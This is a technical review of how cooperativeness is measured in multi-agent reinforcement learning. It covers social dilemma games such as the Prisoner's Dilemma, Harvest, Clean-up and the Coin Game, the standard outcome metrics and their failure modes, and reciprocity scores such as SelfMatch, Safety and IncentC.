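# Measuring cooperativeness in multi-agent learning: the case for common metrics and the obstacles to them

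## What is being measured when a group of learning agents is called cooperative?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, an agent observes some part of the environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers have trained groups of agents to play simulated football, cook soup in a video-game kitchen, and pick apples from a common orchard. In many such settings, the agents can gain by working together. Researchers who propose a new training method often want to show that it made the group more cooperative, but the field has not agreed on how to measure cooperativeness.

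### Games, rewards and dilemmas

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each of N agents, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once all agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode of T steps, $R^i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^i$. Learning algorithms usually maximise a discounted version of this sum, in which later rewards count for less, while measures of group behaviour generally start from the undiscounted sum.

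What cooperation can mean in a Markov game depends on how the agents' rewards are related. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges multi-agent situations by their degree of common interest. Cooperation is impossible at one extreme, in games of pure conflict such as chess, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. At the other extreme, the players' interests coincide, as in a team game, where all agents receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, and the agents' interests in them partly agree and partly conflict. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two actions each, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

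Team games are easy to score because every agent receives the same reward, so no outcome can be good for one agent and bad for another, and there is no reward to divide. The team's total reward in an episode, or the share of matches it wins, is a sufficient score, and every team-game method covered in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses one or the other. However, when one agent does something useful and another gets in the way, the shared reward does not show which of them earned it.

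Mixed-motive games have no such number. For example, two agents might play a Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds, choosing simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 3. If both defect, each receives 1. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. An agent therefore receives more in that round by defecting, whatever its partner does, yet both agents receive less when they both defect than when they both cooperate.

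A game with this structure is a social dilemma. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the two-player case by a set of inequalities, and the payoffs above satisfy all of them. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection (3 > 1) and than being exploited (3 > 0). Two rounds of mutual cooperation must give an agent more than one round as exploiter and one as victim (6 > 5). The agents must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it (5 > 3), or fear, when mutual defection beats being exploited (1 > 0), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

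The table shows what different pairs of agents earn over the 100 rounds. A tit-for-tat agent cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move in every later round.

| Pair | Returns | Total | Cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that always cooperate | 300 and 300 | 600 | 100% |
| Two agents that play tit-for-tat | 300 and 300 | 600 | 100% |
| One always defects, one always cooperates | 500 and 0 | 500 | 50% |
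| Two agents that take turns defecting on each other | 250 and 250 | 500 | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat with an agent that always defects | 99 and 104 | 203 | 0.5% |
| Two agents that always defect | 100 and 100 | 200 | 0% |

Total return separates the best case from the worst, but it gives the same 500 to a pair in which one agent takes everything and to a pair that shares evenly by taking turns. Counting cooperative moves does not distinguish these two pairs either. A measure of equality would, but it would also give the top score to the two defectors, who split a poor result evenly. The rules of the game do not settle whether 500 and 0 is a more cooperative result than 100 and 100, because the answer depends on how one weighs a larger sum against a fairer split.

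Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, concluded that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives, and reported four instead. A researcher can still get a single number by fixing a formula for social welfare in advance, as *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) does when it assesses how actions affect the group. But choosing the formula then requires making the disputed judgement.

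### The call for common metrics

Du and colleagues reviewed the measures that researchers had used for mixed-motive methods up to 2023. All the researchers cared about collective return, the sum of all the agents' returns. Most papers added further measures of how cooperative the agents had become, but Du and colleagues found "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness". The added measures tended to be subjective or heavily tied to one task.

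The review names two existing measures that are more general, sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, rewards arrive) and equality (how evenly the returns are spread). Many of the others are specific to a task or a mechanism. Task-specific metrics count events that exist in only one environment, such as units of waste cleaned. Mechanism-specific metrics count how often agents use a device that the new method introduced, such as gifts sent to other agents. Scores on these metrics can't be compared across tasks or mechanisms. If one method doubles the waste cleaned in one game and another doubles the gifts sent in a second game, the two results don't show which method produces more cooperation.

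Du and colleagues therefore asked for a new set of generally applicable metrics that would cover the core concepts behind the specific ones and give researchers a standard way to benchmark new techniques. Asking for a set of metrics is more modest than asking for a universal score of cooperativeness.

Their finding describes the literature as of December 2023. Some later papers suggest that habits have been slow to change. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social dilemma environments, has a separate metric for each environment, on the ground that return alone does not capture how agents behave. *Beyond Task Performance* (2026) reports that general-purpose measures of cooperation are still lacking, though it covers only variants of one problem, multi-agent foraging. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) again reports several outcome measures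 side by side, including total reward and equality, because a single total can mask high inequality. Three papers cannot represent the whole field, and proposals for general measures have appeared since the review, but the problem it described had clearly not been solved by 2026.

### Three recurring environments

Much of the evidence on cooperation among learning agents comes from a few simple grid worlds. Three of them recur throughout the literature.

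Commons Harvest places agents in an orchard where each apple gives a reward of 1. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and once a patch is bare, nothing grows there again until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. Each agent can gain at first by stripping the patch in front of it, but the whole group loses if they all do so. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents independently in the original version, the agents at their worst collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they acted at random. These agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) used the same regrowth rule but replaced the time-out with a fine. The game has also been called Commons and Harvest, so two papers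 that report results "on Harvest" may not have used the same game.

In Clean-up, waste builds up in a river away from the orchard where apples grow. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and above a certain level none grow at all. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just above that level, so no agent can eat until some agent has cleaned. Only apples give a reward, so an agent does best by staying in the orchard while others clean, and an agent that spends the whole episode at the river earns nothing. Hughes and colleagues class Clean-up as a public goods dilemma, in which the cooperator pays a cost to provide something that all share, and Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which the cooperator gives up a personal benefit. Because cooperating means cleaning the river in Clean-up but leaving some apples unpicked in Harvest, a count designed for one game has no obvious counterpart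 in the other.

The Coin Game has two players, one red and one blue, who move around a small grid on which red and blue coins appear. Picking up any coin gives a player 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes the other player lose 2. If both players take every coin they can reach, about half of the coins each one takes are the other's colour. On average, a coin then gives its taker 1 point and makes the other player lose 1, so both can expect to finish with 0. If each takes only its own colour, both gain points and neither loses any. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich trained some pairs on their own rewards and others on the sum of both players' rewards. Players averaged 2 points per game in the first group and 68 in the second. Researchers usually measure cooperation in this game by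 the share of coins that match the collector's colour. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners picked up coins regardless of colour, while pairs trained with their method, which takes into account how the partner will learn, chose their own colour about 80% of the time.

### Four meanings of "cooperative"

Researchers who call the agents in these games cooperative may be describing an outcome, an action, a propensity or a capability. Some of these can be present without others, so a good measure of one may be a poor measure of another.

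A group's outcome is how much reward it collects, over how long, and how that reward is divided. A number computed from the rewards alone is an outcome measure. Outcomes are the natural concern of someone who takes what Dafoe and colleagues call the planner perspective, and so wants an interacting population to do well and cares less about the merits of any one member. But good outcomes can arise without cooperation. Early in the training runs of Perolat and colleagues, the group's total reward was already close to the highest it ever reached. This was because the agents were still moving at random and had not yet learned to harvest quickly enough to do damage, not because they were showing restraint.

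Cooperative actions can be counted when a game's rules label one of the moves as cooperative, as in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, defines the cooperation rate as the share of rounds in which the agent chose "Cooperate". In Harvest, agents can only step, turn and fire beams, and none of these moves is labelled cooperative. Leibo and colleagues therefore hold that cooperativeness applies to whole policies, not to elementary actions, and that it may come in degrees. Lerer and Peysakhovich avoid the need for a label by defining cooperative policies as those that maximise the sum of both players' payoffs, which in effect defines the behaviour by its outcome. They consider this reasonable for the symmetric games they study, but point out that people also care about how gains are distributed.

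A propensity is what an agent tends to do when it could do otherwise. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about language models, defines cooperativeness as a propensity to prefer joint outcomes. It treats competitiveness as a separate trait, since an agent can be high on both or low on both. Propensities are hard to infer from behaviour with a single partner. The tit-for-tat agent in the table follows the same policy with every partner, but it cooperates in all 100 rounds with a copy of itself and in only one round with a constant defector. Two tit-for-tat players also produce the same record as two unconditional cooperators, and only a partner that defects would reveal the difference.

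Dafoe and colleagues list several capabilities that cooperation draws on, including understanding other agents, communicating with them and making credible commitments. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) treats cooperative intelligence more broadly, as achieving mutual gains across many environments and with many kinds of co-player. Knowing how to cooperate is different from wanting to, and an agent may have either without the other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes the extent to which agents want to cooperate from their access to the conditions that make cooperation possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also discusses both cooperative dispositions and cooperative capabilities, and gives vengefulness as an example of a disposition that developers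 might try to reduce.

A count of cooperative acts can fail to distinguish an agent that is unable to cooperate from one that has learned not to. In one experiment, Hughes and colleagues compared the payoffs of contributors and free-riders to check that Clean-up is a real dilemma for five agents. They made the free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean. Such an agent scores zero on waste cleaned, but so does an agent that could clean and has learned to leave the work to others.

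The metrics that Du and colleagues grouped under cooperativeness mix these meanings. Equality describes an outcome, while waste cleaned and gifts sent are counts of actions, which researchers often treat as evidence of a propensity. Anyone who wants to replace them with common metrics therefore has to decide first which of the four meanings each new metric should measure.

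## What do the standard group outcome measures capture, and where do they fail?

Outcomes are the easiest of the four meanings to measure, because a researcher can compute them without deciding which actions count as cooperative. The usual measures come from Perolat and colleagues, who summarised the behaviour of their Harvest agents by efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Researchers still use these measures. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses all four to score policies that a language model has written as code, and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) also takes its measures from Perolat and colleagues.

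### The four formulas

The formulas describe a group of N agents over an episode of T steps, in which agent i earns the return $R^i$. Efficiency, written U for "utilitarian", is the group's total reward per step:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} R^i}{T}$$

Equality, E, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe how unevenly a population's income is spread. The Gini coefficient is the average gap in return between two agents, taken over all pairs, divided by twice the average return. If $R_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of all the agents' returns, this gives:

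$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N R_{\text{total}}}$$

When all the agents earn the same positive amount, every gap is zero and E is 1.

Sustainability, S, is the average time at which rewards arrive. For each agent, $t^i$ is the mean of the step numbers at which that agent received a positive reward, and S is the mean of these values over the group:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} t^i$$

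An agent that eats apples at steps 100, 200 and 600 has a $t^i$ of 300. S is low if a group strips the orchard early in the episode, and about 500 if it picks apples at an even rate for 1,000 steps.

Peace, P, is the average number of agents in play at each step, leaving out those in a time-out because another agent's beam has hit them:

$$P = N - \frac{\text{total steps spent in time-out}}{T}$$

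If each of 12 agents spends 100 of the 1,000 steps in time-out, P is 10.8. Perolat and colleagues call all four numbers social outcome metrics, but P does not depend on the rewards. It is task-specific because it is based on an event that exists only in games with a time-out beam.

### What happened in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues studied how self-interested learners use a shared resource when nobody tells them how to share it. Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own rewards. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates each action's future reward and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random moves gradually fell to one in ten. The experiments for which the paper gives a group size had twelve agents.

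Training went through three phases. The first, which the paper calls naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. The agents wandered and ate the apples they came across. They found no benefit in tagging one another and soon stopped, so P rose. U was already near its peak. S also started high but fell steadily as the agents got better at finding apples.

The second phase, tragedy, began when the agents became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back. S dropped sharply, and U fell too. At the worst point, the orchard was bare by about step 500 of each episode.

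Recovery began after roughly 1,500 episodes, in the phase the paper calls maturity. The agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and eat what the rivals would have eaten, and later did this even when apples were less scarce. P fell steadily, while U and S climbed back to slightly above their original levels. Tagging raised U and S because an agent in time-out cannot eat, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues ran the experiment again without the tagging action, S ended considerably lower.

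The untrained agents therefore scored nearly as well on sustainability as the mature ones, though neither group showed restraint. The mature agents kept one another away from the food by force. Late in training, an agent that tagged earned more than one that did not, regardless of how many others tagged, but the average return was highest when seven of the agents did not tag. High values of U and S can thus come from incompetence or conflict as well as cooperation.

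The experiment still supports reporting several measures. The total return would have shown the collapse and the recovery, but only P showed that the agents were fighting during the recovery.

### The same measures in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma makes it easier to see what changes each measure. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the same six pairs as before. It omits P, which is 2 for every pair because no agent can be put in time-out in this game.

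| Pair | U | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that always cooperate | 6 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Two agents that play tit-for-tat | 6 | 1 | 50.5 |
| One always defects, one always cooperates | 5 | 0.5 | 50.5 for the defector, undefined for the cooperator |
| Two agents that take turns defecting on each other | 5 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Tit-for-tat with an agent that always defects | 2.03 | 0.99 | 50.75 |
| Two agents that always defect | 2 | 1 | 50.5 |

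Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give an E of 1, because the two agents earn the same in each case. Both also give an S of 50.5, the mean of the numbers from 1 to 100, because both agents earn something in every round. Only U differs between mutual cooperation, the best outcome for the group, and mutual defection, the worst.

U and E together distinguish the pair in which one agent takes everything from the pair that takes turns, since U is 5 for both but E is only 0.5 for the one-sided pair. But they don't determine how to weigh a larger sum against a fairer split.

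The pair with the highest S in the table defects almost all the time. The tit-for-tat agent cooperates in the first round and earns nothing, then earns 1 point in each of the other 99 rounds. Because its rewards start one round later, its average time of reward rises from 50.5 to 51. This pair is no more sustainable than the others. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has no resource that the players could use up, so S does not measure sustainability in this game.

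Trained agents can also be equal because they are all doing badly. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* compares several kinds of agent in a two-player version of Harvest. Ordinary selfish agents had the highest equality, at 0.99, but their U was only 0.49. Agents trained with the paper's method, which also gives weight to the other agent's reward and to fairness, had a slightly lower equality of 0.96 and a much higher U of 0.72. The comparison rests on one random seed, so the small difference in equality may mean little, but the selfish agents' near-perfect equality is hard to read as evidence of cooperation.

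### Where equality breaks down

When all returns are zero or more, E can't reach 0 with the original formula. Its lowest possible value for N agents is 1/N, which is 0.5 for a pair and about 0.08 for a group of twelve. E takes this value when one agent earns everything. Suppose that four agents earn 40, 0, 0 and 0. The gaps over all ordered pairs add up to 240 and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, so E is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25. More generally, if k of the N agents share everything equally and the rest get nothing, E equals k/N.

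This makes it misleading to compare scores between groups of different sizes. In a pair, an E of 0.5 means that one agent took everything. In a group of twelve, the same score could mean that six agents shared the rewards equally while the other six got nothing. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* removes the floor by replacing N with N − 1 in the denominator, so that a monopoly scores 0 in a group of any size. However, its scores are not comparable with those from the original formula. For two agents, 0.60 on the new scale corresponds to 0.80 on the old one.

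Negative returns cause a more serious problem because the denominator includes the sum of returns. If one agent earns 5 and another earns −3, the gaps add up to 16 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so E is −1. When the total is negative, inequality pushes E above 1. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. After 100 rounds of one-sided exploitation, the returns would be 0 and −300 and E would be 1.5, a better score than the 1 that two cooperators would get. S would be undefined whatever the agents did, because no reward in the game is positive. The paper avoids both problems by measuring cooperation in this game as the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate.

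In the Coin Game, two players who take every coin can expect a total close to zero, where a small change in scores can change E greatly. If they end with 3 and −2, E is −1.5. If they end with 2 and −3, E is 3.5, even though the gap between them is still 5 points and they may have behaved in much the same way.

Negative returns also occur in the versions of Harvest and Clean-up that Hughes and colleagues introduced. An agent can give up 1 point to fire a punishment beam that fines another agent 50 points, the value of 50 apples. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* reports that in Clean-up every method it tested had negative returns at the start of training, because untrained agents fired the beam so often. A curve of E over training is hard to interpret in such games until agents fine each other less often.

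The effect is sometimes small. In the Harvest game of Altmann and colleagues, every agent loses 0.01 per step, so an agent that eats nothing ends up with a return slightly below zero. They estimate that in a two-agent version an exploiter earns about 0.9 per step and its victim about −0.01, which gives an E of 0.49, just under the floor of 0.5.

Even when all returns are positive, E depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not change any agent's incentives, because every agent would receive the extra points whatever it did. But the exploiter and its victim would then earn 1,500 and 1,000 instead of 500 and 0, and E would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves E unchanged, but rescaling only one agent's rewards changes it.

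E also depends on whether a researcher computes it for each episode or from returns added up over many episodes. Suppose one of two agents wins everything in odd episodes and the other wins everything in even ones. E is 0.5 in each episode, but 1 if the researcher adds up the returns first. Perolat and colleagues' formulas for U, S and P include an average over episodes, but their formula for E does not, so a reader can't tell from it which calculation to use.

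Perolat and colleagues built maps with walled regions and found more inequality where a region had a single entrance, because the first agent to learn how to guard its region could keep the others out. The early leader later lost its advantage on one of these maps, but the rest of the group never caught up on another, where some regions had more densely packed apples than others. The researchers had to track the most successful agent's reward throughout training to see this difference, because calculating equality (E) separately for each episode does not show whether the same agent keeps winning.

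Finally, E is highest when all agents get equal returns, even if they had different opportunities or did different amounts of work. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies asymmetric dilemmas, in which some agents face a stronger conflict between their own interests and the group's than others do. Equal returns are much less obviously the right target in such games.

### What sustainability leaves out

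S measures when rewards arrive, but not their size or number. A group that eats 500 apples at an even rate over 1,000 steps has an S of about 500. A group that eats nothing until the last ten steps and then picks one apple per agent has an S above 990. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* and *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* both interpret a higher S as a sign that resources remain available until later. That is reasonable when two groups have similar harvests, but a high S can also mean that a group wasted most of the episode.

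S gives equal weight to the average reward time of every agent in the group. If one agent eats 200 apples at an average time of step 300 and another eats a single apple at step 900, S is 600, even though almost all the eating happened much earlier. S also doesn't show gaps, since rewards that come only in the first and last 100 steps give the same S as a steady flow.

An agent that never earns a positive reward has no average time of reward, and the formula does not cover this case. In the exploited pair, S is 50.5 if the victim is left out and 25.25 if its time is counted as zero. The choice matters most for groups in which some agents get nothing, which are often the groups of interest to a researcher looking for failures of cooperation.

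S also grows with episode length. Altmann and colleagues use Harvest episodes of 250 steps, in which an even flow of apples gives an S of about 125. In the 1,000-step episodes of Perolat and colleagues, the same S would mean that the agents ate most of the apples early. Dividing S by T would give an even flow a value of about 0.5 in both cases, but it would not fix the other problems.

A late reward also means different things in different games. In Harvest, rewards stop early if the agents have destroyed the orchard, so S tracks something that people would recognise as sustainability. In Clean-up, agents have to clean before they can eat. If one group starts cleaning at once and eats steadily from step 50 to step 1,000, and another puts off cleaning and eats steadily from step 500 to step 1,000, their values of S are about 525 and 750, so the group that delayed scores better. In their main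 comparisons, Hughes and colleagues plot sustainability for Harvest but not for Clean-up, where they plot equality and the amount of cleaning.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* applies S to Clean-up and to Gathering, a game in which apples reappear every 25 steps. Agents can fight over the apples but can't stop them from growing back, so a fall in S in Gathering would need an explanation other than a ruined resource.

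### One name, several quantities

Two papers may report "efficiency" or "P" and mean different things. The confusion over U began in the original paper, where Perolat and colleagues first describe U as the total of all rewards obtained by all agents, and then define it in words as the average over players of the sum of rewards. Their formula divides the total by the number of steps, not by the number of players. If 12 agents collect 1,200 apples in 1,000 steps, U is 1,200, 100 or 1.2, depending on which of the three definitions is used. Hughes and colleagues repeat the wording and the formula, and call the result collective return. *Fairness over Equality* describes efficiency as total reward per step, which matches the formula, while Altmann and colleagues use the undivided total.

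Methods compared in one game with a fixed number of agents and steps rank the same whether a paper reports the group outcome as a total or an average. The choice matters when someone compares numbers across papers or varies the group size. For example, adding agents to a game can raise the total while lowering the average per agent.

A fine also lowers U just as a missing apple does. In one of Hughes and colleagues' Harvest experiments, some agents received a penalty during training whenever others were earning more than they were. These agents learned to fine those that overharvested, and the group used the orchard more sustainably. But every successful fine took 51 points from the total (50 from the target and 1 from the agent that imposed it), and the group lost much of its return to fines. Hughes and colleagues therefore plotted apples eaten alongside collective return. Apples eaten showed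 how well the group managed the orchard, and comparing the two measures showed how much return the group lost to enforcement.

P stands for peace in Perolat and colleagues' paper, but Hughes and colleagues use it for the number of waste cells that the agents clean in Clean-up. Measuring peace would have been useless in their games because a fine does not remove anyone from play, so peace would always equal N, the number of agents.

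Papers that keep the original idea differ in other ways. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) defines P as the proportion of time steps in which agents are not tagged. Under this definition, the group of twelve whose members each spend 100 of 1,000 steps in time-out has a P of 0.9 instead of 10.8. *Fairness over Equality* describes peace as the degree to which agents' policies show defecting behaviour. The original experiment does not support this interpretation, since the spread of tagging allowed the orchard to recover. Agents can also defect thoroughly in Harvest without tagging anyone, as they did when the tagging action was switched off.

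### Two changes to the standard measures

Altmann and colleagues had to decide which rewards to put into the formulas. Their method, DRIVE, lets neighbouring agents exchange messages about their rewards and adjusts the rewards each one learns from, so that agents no longer gain by exploiting a neighbour. They tested whether it would still work if the game's rewards changed during training. The rewards grew steadily in one test, shrank in another, rose in steps in a third, and rose and fell by gradually smaller amounts in a fourth.

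They computed U, E, S and P from the game's original rewards, not the modified ones the agents learned from. Otherwise, the measures would have changed even if the agents' behaviour had not. Under the steady increase, rewards were five times their original size by the last of the 4,000 rounds of training, so U would have grown fivefold for identical behaviour. The fourth test would have distorted the measures more, because it added 0.001 to every reward while shrinking the original rewards towards zero. By the end, agents would have received a tiny positive reward at nearly every step, whether or not they ate anything. S would have settled at the middle of the episode and E would have approached 1, even for a group that had stripped the orchard.

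Using the original rewards removes this artefact, and the same should be done for any method that changes the rewards agents learn from. The four measures can still disagree. When rewards shrank or followed the wave, agents trained with a rival method, in which they exchange fixed-size tokens, became much less sustainable but were still more peaceful than those trained with DRIVE.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* changes what the equality formula is applied to. The manuscript appeared in July 2026 but carries the header of a 2022 conference, so it may reflect older practice. It adds what it calls the mutual metric, M, which measures how evenly the agents share the work. If $L^i$ is the number of steps in which agent i fires its cleaning beam, and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of these numbers over the group, then:

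$$M = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} |L^i - L^j|}{2(N-1) L_{\text{total}}}$$

M is 1 if all agents clean equally often and 0 if one agent does all the cleaning. It can't fall outside this range because an agent can't do a negative amount of work. M is undefined if nobody cleans.

M is meant to catch groups that share the rewards more evenly than the work. The paper tested it on pairs of agents in a harder version of Clean-up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs trained with the inequity aversion method of Hughes and colleagues, which penalises differences in reward, had an E of 0.60 but an M of only 0.22. In seven of their ten runs, one agent cleaned regularly and the other cleaned little or not at all. According to the paper, the free-rider evened out the rewards mostly by leaving some apples for its partner rather than by cleaning. With the paper's own method, both agents cleaned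 regularly in nine of ten runs, and E and M were 0.77 and 0.74.

In these experiments, the pairs that shared the work equally also collected more reward for each use of the cleaning beam. But in Hughes and colleagues' Clean-up experiments, the successful groups of five achieved a large collective return with two agents that consistently did a lot of cleaning. If those two cleaned equally and the other three did nothing, M would be 0.25. A low M can therefore describe either free-riding or a division of labour that serves the group well.

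M also requires someone to decide which actions count as work, while U, E and S do not. In Clean-up the choice is easy, although counting beam uses gives an agent credit even when it removes no waste. In Harvest, agents cooperate by leaving apples on the ground, so there is no such action to count, and the paper reports only U and E.

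## How is reciprocity measured?

The outcome measures can't distinguish a pair of tit-for-tat agents from a pair of unconditional cooperators, although only a tit-for-tat agent would stop cooperating if its partner did. An agent reciprocates to the extent that it helps partners that help it and withholds help from those that don't, or harms them. Du and colleagues consider reciprocity necessary for any agent that deals with strangers, because it must cooperate with like-minded partners and still withstand attempts to exploit it.

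Reciprocity concerns what an agent would do with different partners, so the total reward of a single group cannot reveal it. A researcher has to vary the partner's behaviour and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

### Comparing moves within one game

Where the rules label each move as cooperation or defection, a researcher can compare what an agent does after its partner cooperates with what it does after its partner defects. *M3-BENCH* defines reciprocation as the difference between two probabilities:

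$$\text{reciprocation} = p_C - p_D$$

Here $p_C$ is the probability that the agent cooperates in the round after its partner cooperates, and $p_D$ is the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. With a partner that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, tit-for-tat scores 1 and an unconditional cooperator scores 0. If the partner always makes the same move, one of the probabilities can't be estimated and the score is undefined. Two tit-for-tat agents never defect on each other, so neither gets a score.

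A record can be misleading even when it contains both cooperation and defection. In the pair that takes turns defecting, each agent's move always matches its partner's previous move, so both agents score a perfect 1. But two agents that ignored each other would leave the same record if one defected in every odd round and the other in every even round. Pairing each agent with a constant defector would distinguish the two cases, because a reciprocator would stop cooperating, while an agent on a fixed schedule would still cooperate in half the rounds.

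### Three scores from fixed partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich vary the partner systematically. They test a strategy with a copy of itself, with a cooperator (C) and with a defector (D), and compute three scores from the payoffs. Let $S_1(X, Y)$ be the expected return of an agent that plays strategy X with a partner that plays Y, and let $S_2(X, Y)$ be the partner's expected return. Then:

$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = S_1(X, X)$$

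$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X, D) - S_1(D, D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X) = S_2(X, C) - S_2(X, D)$$

SelfMatch is how well the strategy does when paired with itself. Safety is what the strategy earns against a defector minus what it would have earned by defecting too, so a large negative value means a defector can exploit the strategy. IncentC is how much a partner gains by cooperating with the strategy instead of defecting on it. The table gives the scores for three strategies in the 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

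| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 − 100 = −1 | 300 − 104 = 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 0 − 100 = −100 | 300 − 500 = −200 |
| Always defect | 100 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 − 100 = −100 |

Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation have the same SelfMatch but differ clearly on the other two scores. Tit-for-tat loses one point to a defector, in the first round, and its partner earns 196 more points by cooperating than by defecting. An unconditional cooperator loses 100 points to a defector, and its partner earns 200 more points by defecting than by cooperating. Constant defection is safe by definition, but it scores badly with itself and gives its partner no reason to cooperate.

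The scores only cover partners that always cooperate or always defect. An unforgiving strategy, which cooperates until its partner's first defection and then defects for the rest of the game, gets the same scores as tit-for-tat (300, −1 and 196). But if an otherwise cooperative partner defects once by mistake, in round 10, it finishes with 299 points when playing tit-for-tat, which retaliates for one round, and 32 when playing the unforgiving strategy. A third test partner that occasionally defects by mistake would show this difference.

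All three scores are also in the game's own units. In a game of T rounds, tit-for-tat's IncentC is 2T − 4, which is 16 for 10 rounds and 196 for 100. In a single round it is −2, because tit-for-tat has no later round in which to respond. A reader therefore can't compare scores across games without knowing each game's length and the size of its payoffs.

### Games without labelled moves

In a game like Pong or the Coin Game, researchers have to supply the cooperator and the defector. Lerer and Peysakhovich use selfishly trained agents as defectors and agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards as cooperators. They then build a version of tit-for-tat, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), that switches between the two trained policies. Whenever its partner departs from the cooperative policy, amTFT estimates how much the partner stands to gain and adds this to a running debit. Once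 the debit passes a threshold, amTFT follows the defecting policy for long enough to cancel the debit.

This requires an agent to see what its partner does and predict the consequences. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed a simpler rule, called CCC. A CCC agent looks only at its own accumulated reward, cooperating while that reward is above a threshold and defecting otherwise. The threshold is set between what the agent would expect to have earned by then with a cooperator and with a defector. The rule works even when the agents can't see each other, as in the paper's Fishery game, where they fish from opposite sides of a lake and cooperate by letting young fish swim across and mature.

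The paper compares the two rules in a modified Pong, in which a player that scores gets 1 point and the other player loses 2. Trained cooperators hit the ball gently back and forth and nobody scores. In a second, risky version, the player who concedes a goal loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2. The table gives each score for ordinary Pong and then for risky Pong.

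| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cooperator | 0 / −0.7 | −18.4 / −23.6 | −12.3 / −12.8 |
| Trained defector | −5.9 / −5.8 | 0 / 0 | −18.4 / −22.6 |
| CCC | 0 / −0.2 | −4.6 / −12.2 | 3.3 / −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 / −3.6 | −5.2 / −3.1 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, a partner does better by cooperating than by defecting, whether it plays with a CCC agent or an amTFT agent. In risky Pong, this is still true with amTFT, but the partner does better by defecting against CCC. A CCC agent detects a defector only by losing points itself, and after five goals against it there is still a 59% chance that it has lost none. The games lasted 1,000 steps, which was too short for the agent to detect defectors reliably. CCC's theoretical guarantees hold only in the long run, so the same strategy could get better scores in a longer game.

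The two rules also differ on what an agent should reciprocate. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing between two dice, one that usually splits it evenly and one that usually splits it unfairly. An agent using a rule like CCC would treat the chooser as a defector whenever the split was unfair, whereas an agent using a rule like amTFT would judge the chooser by which die they picked. Human subjects rely heavily on the outcome of the throw, so a measure that counts only responses to intentions would miss much of human reciprocity.

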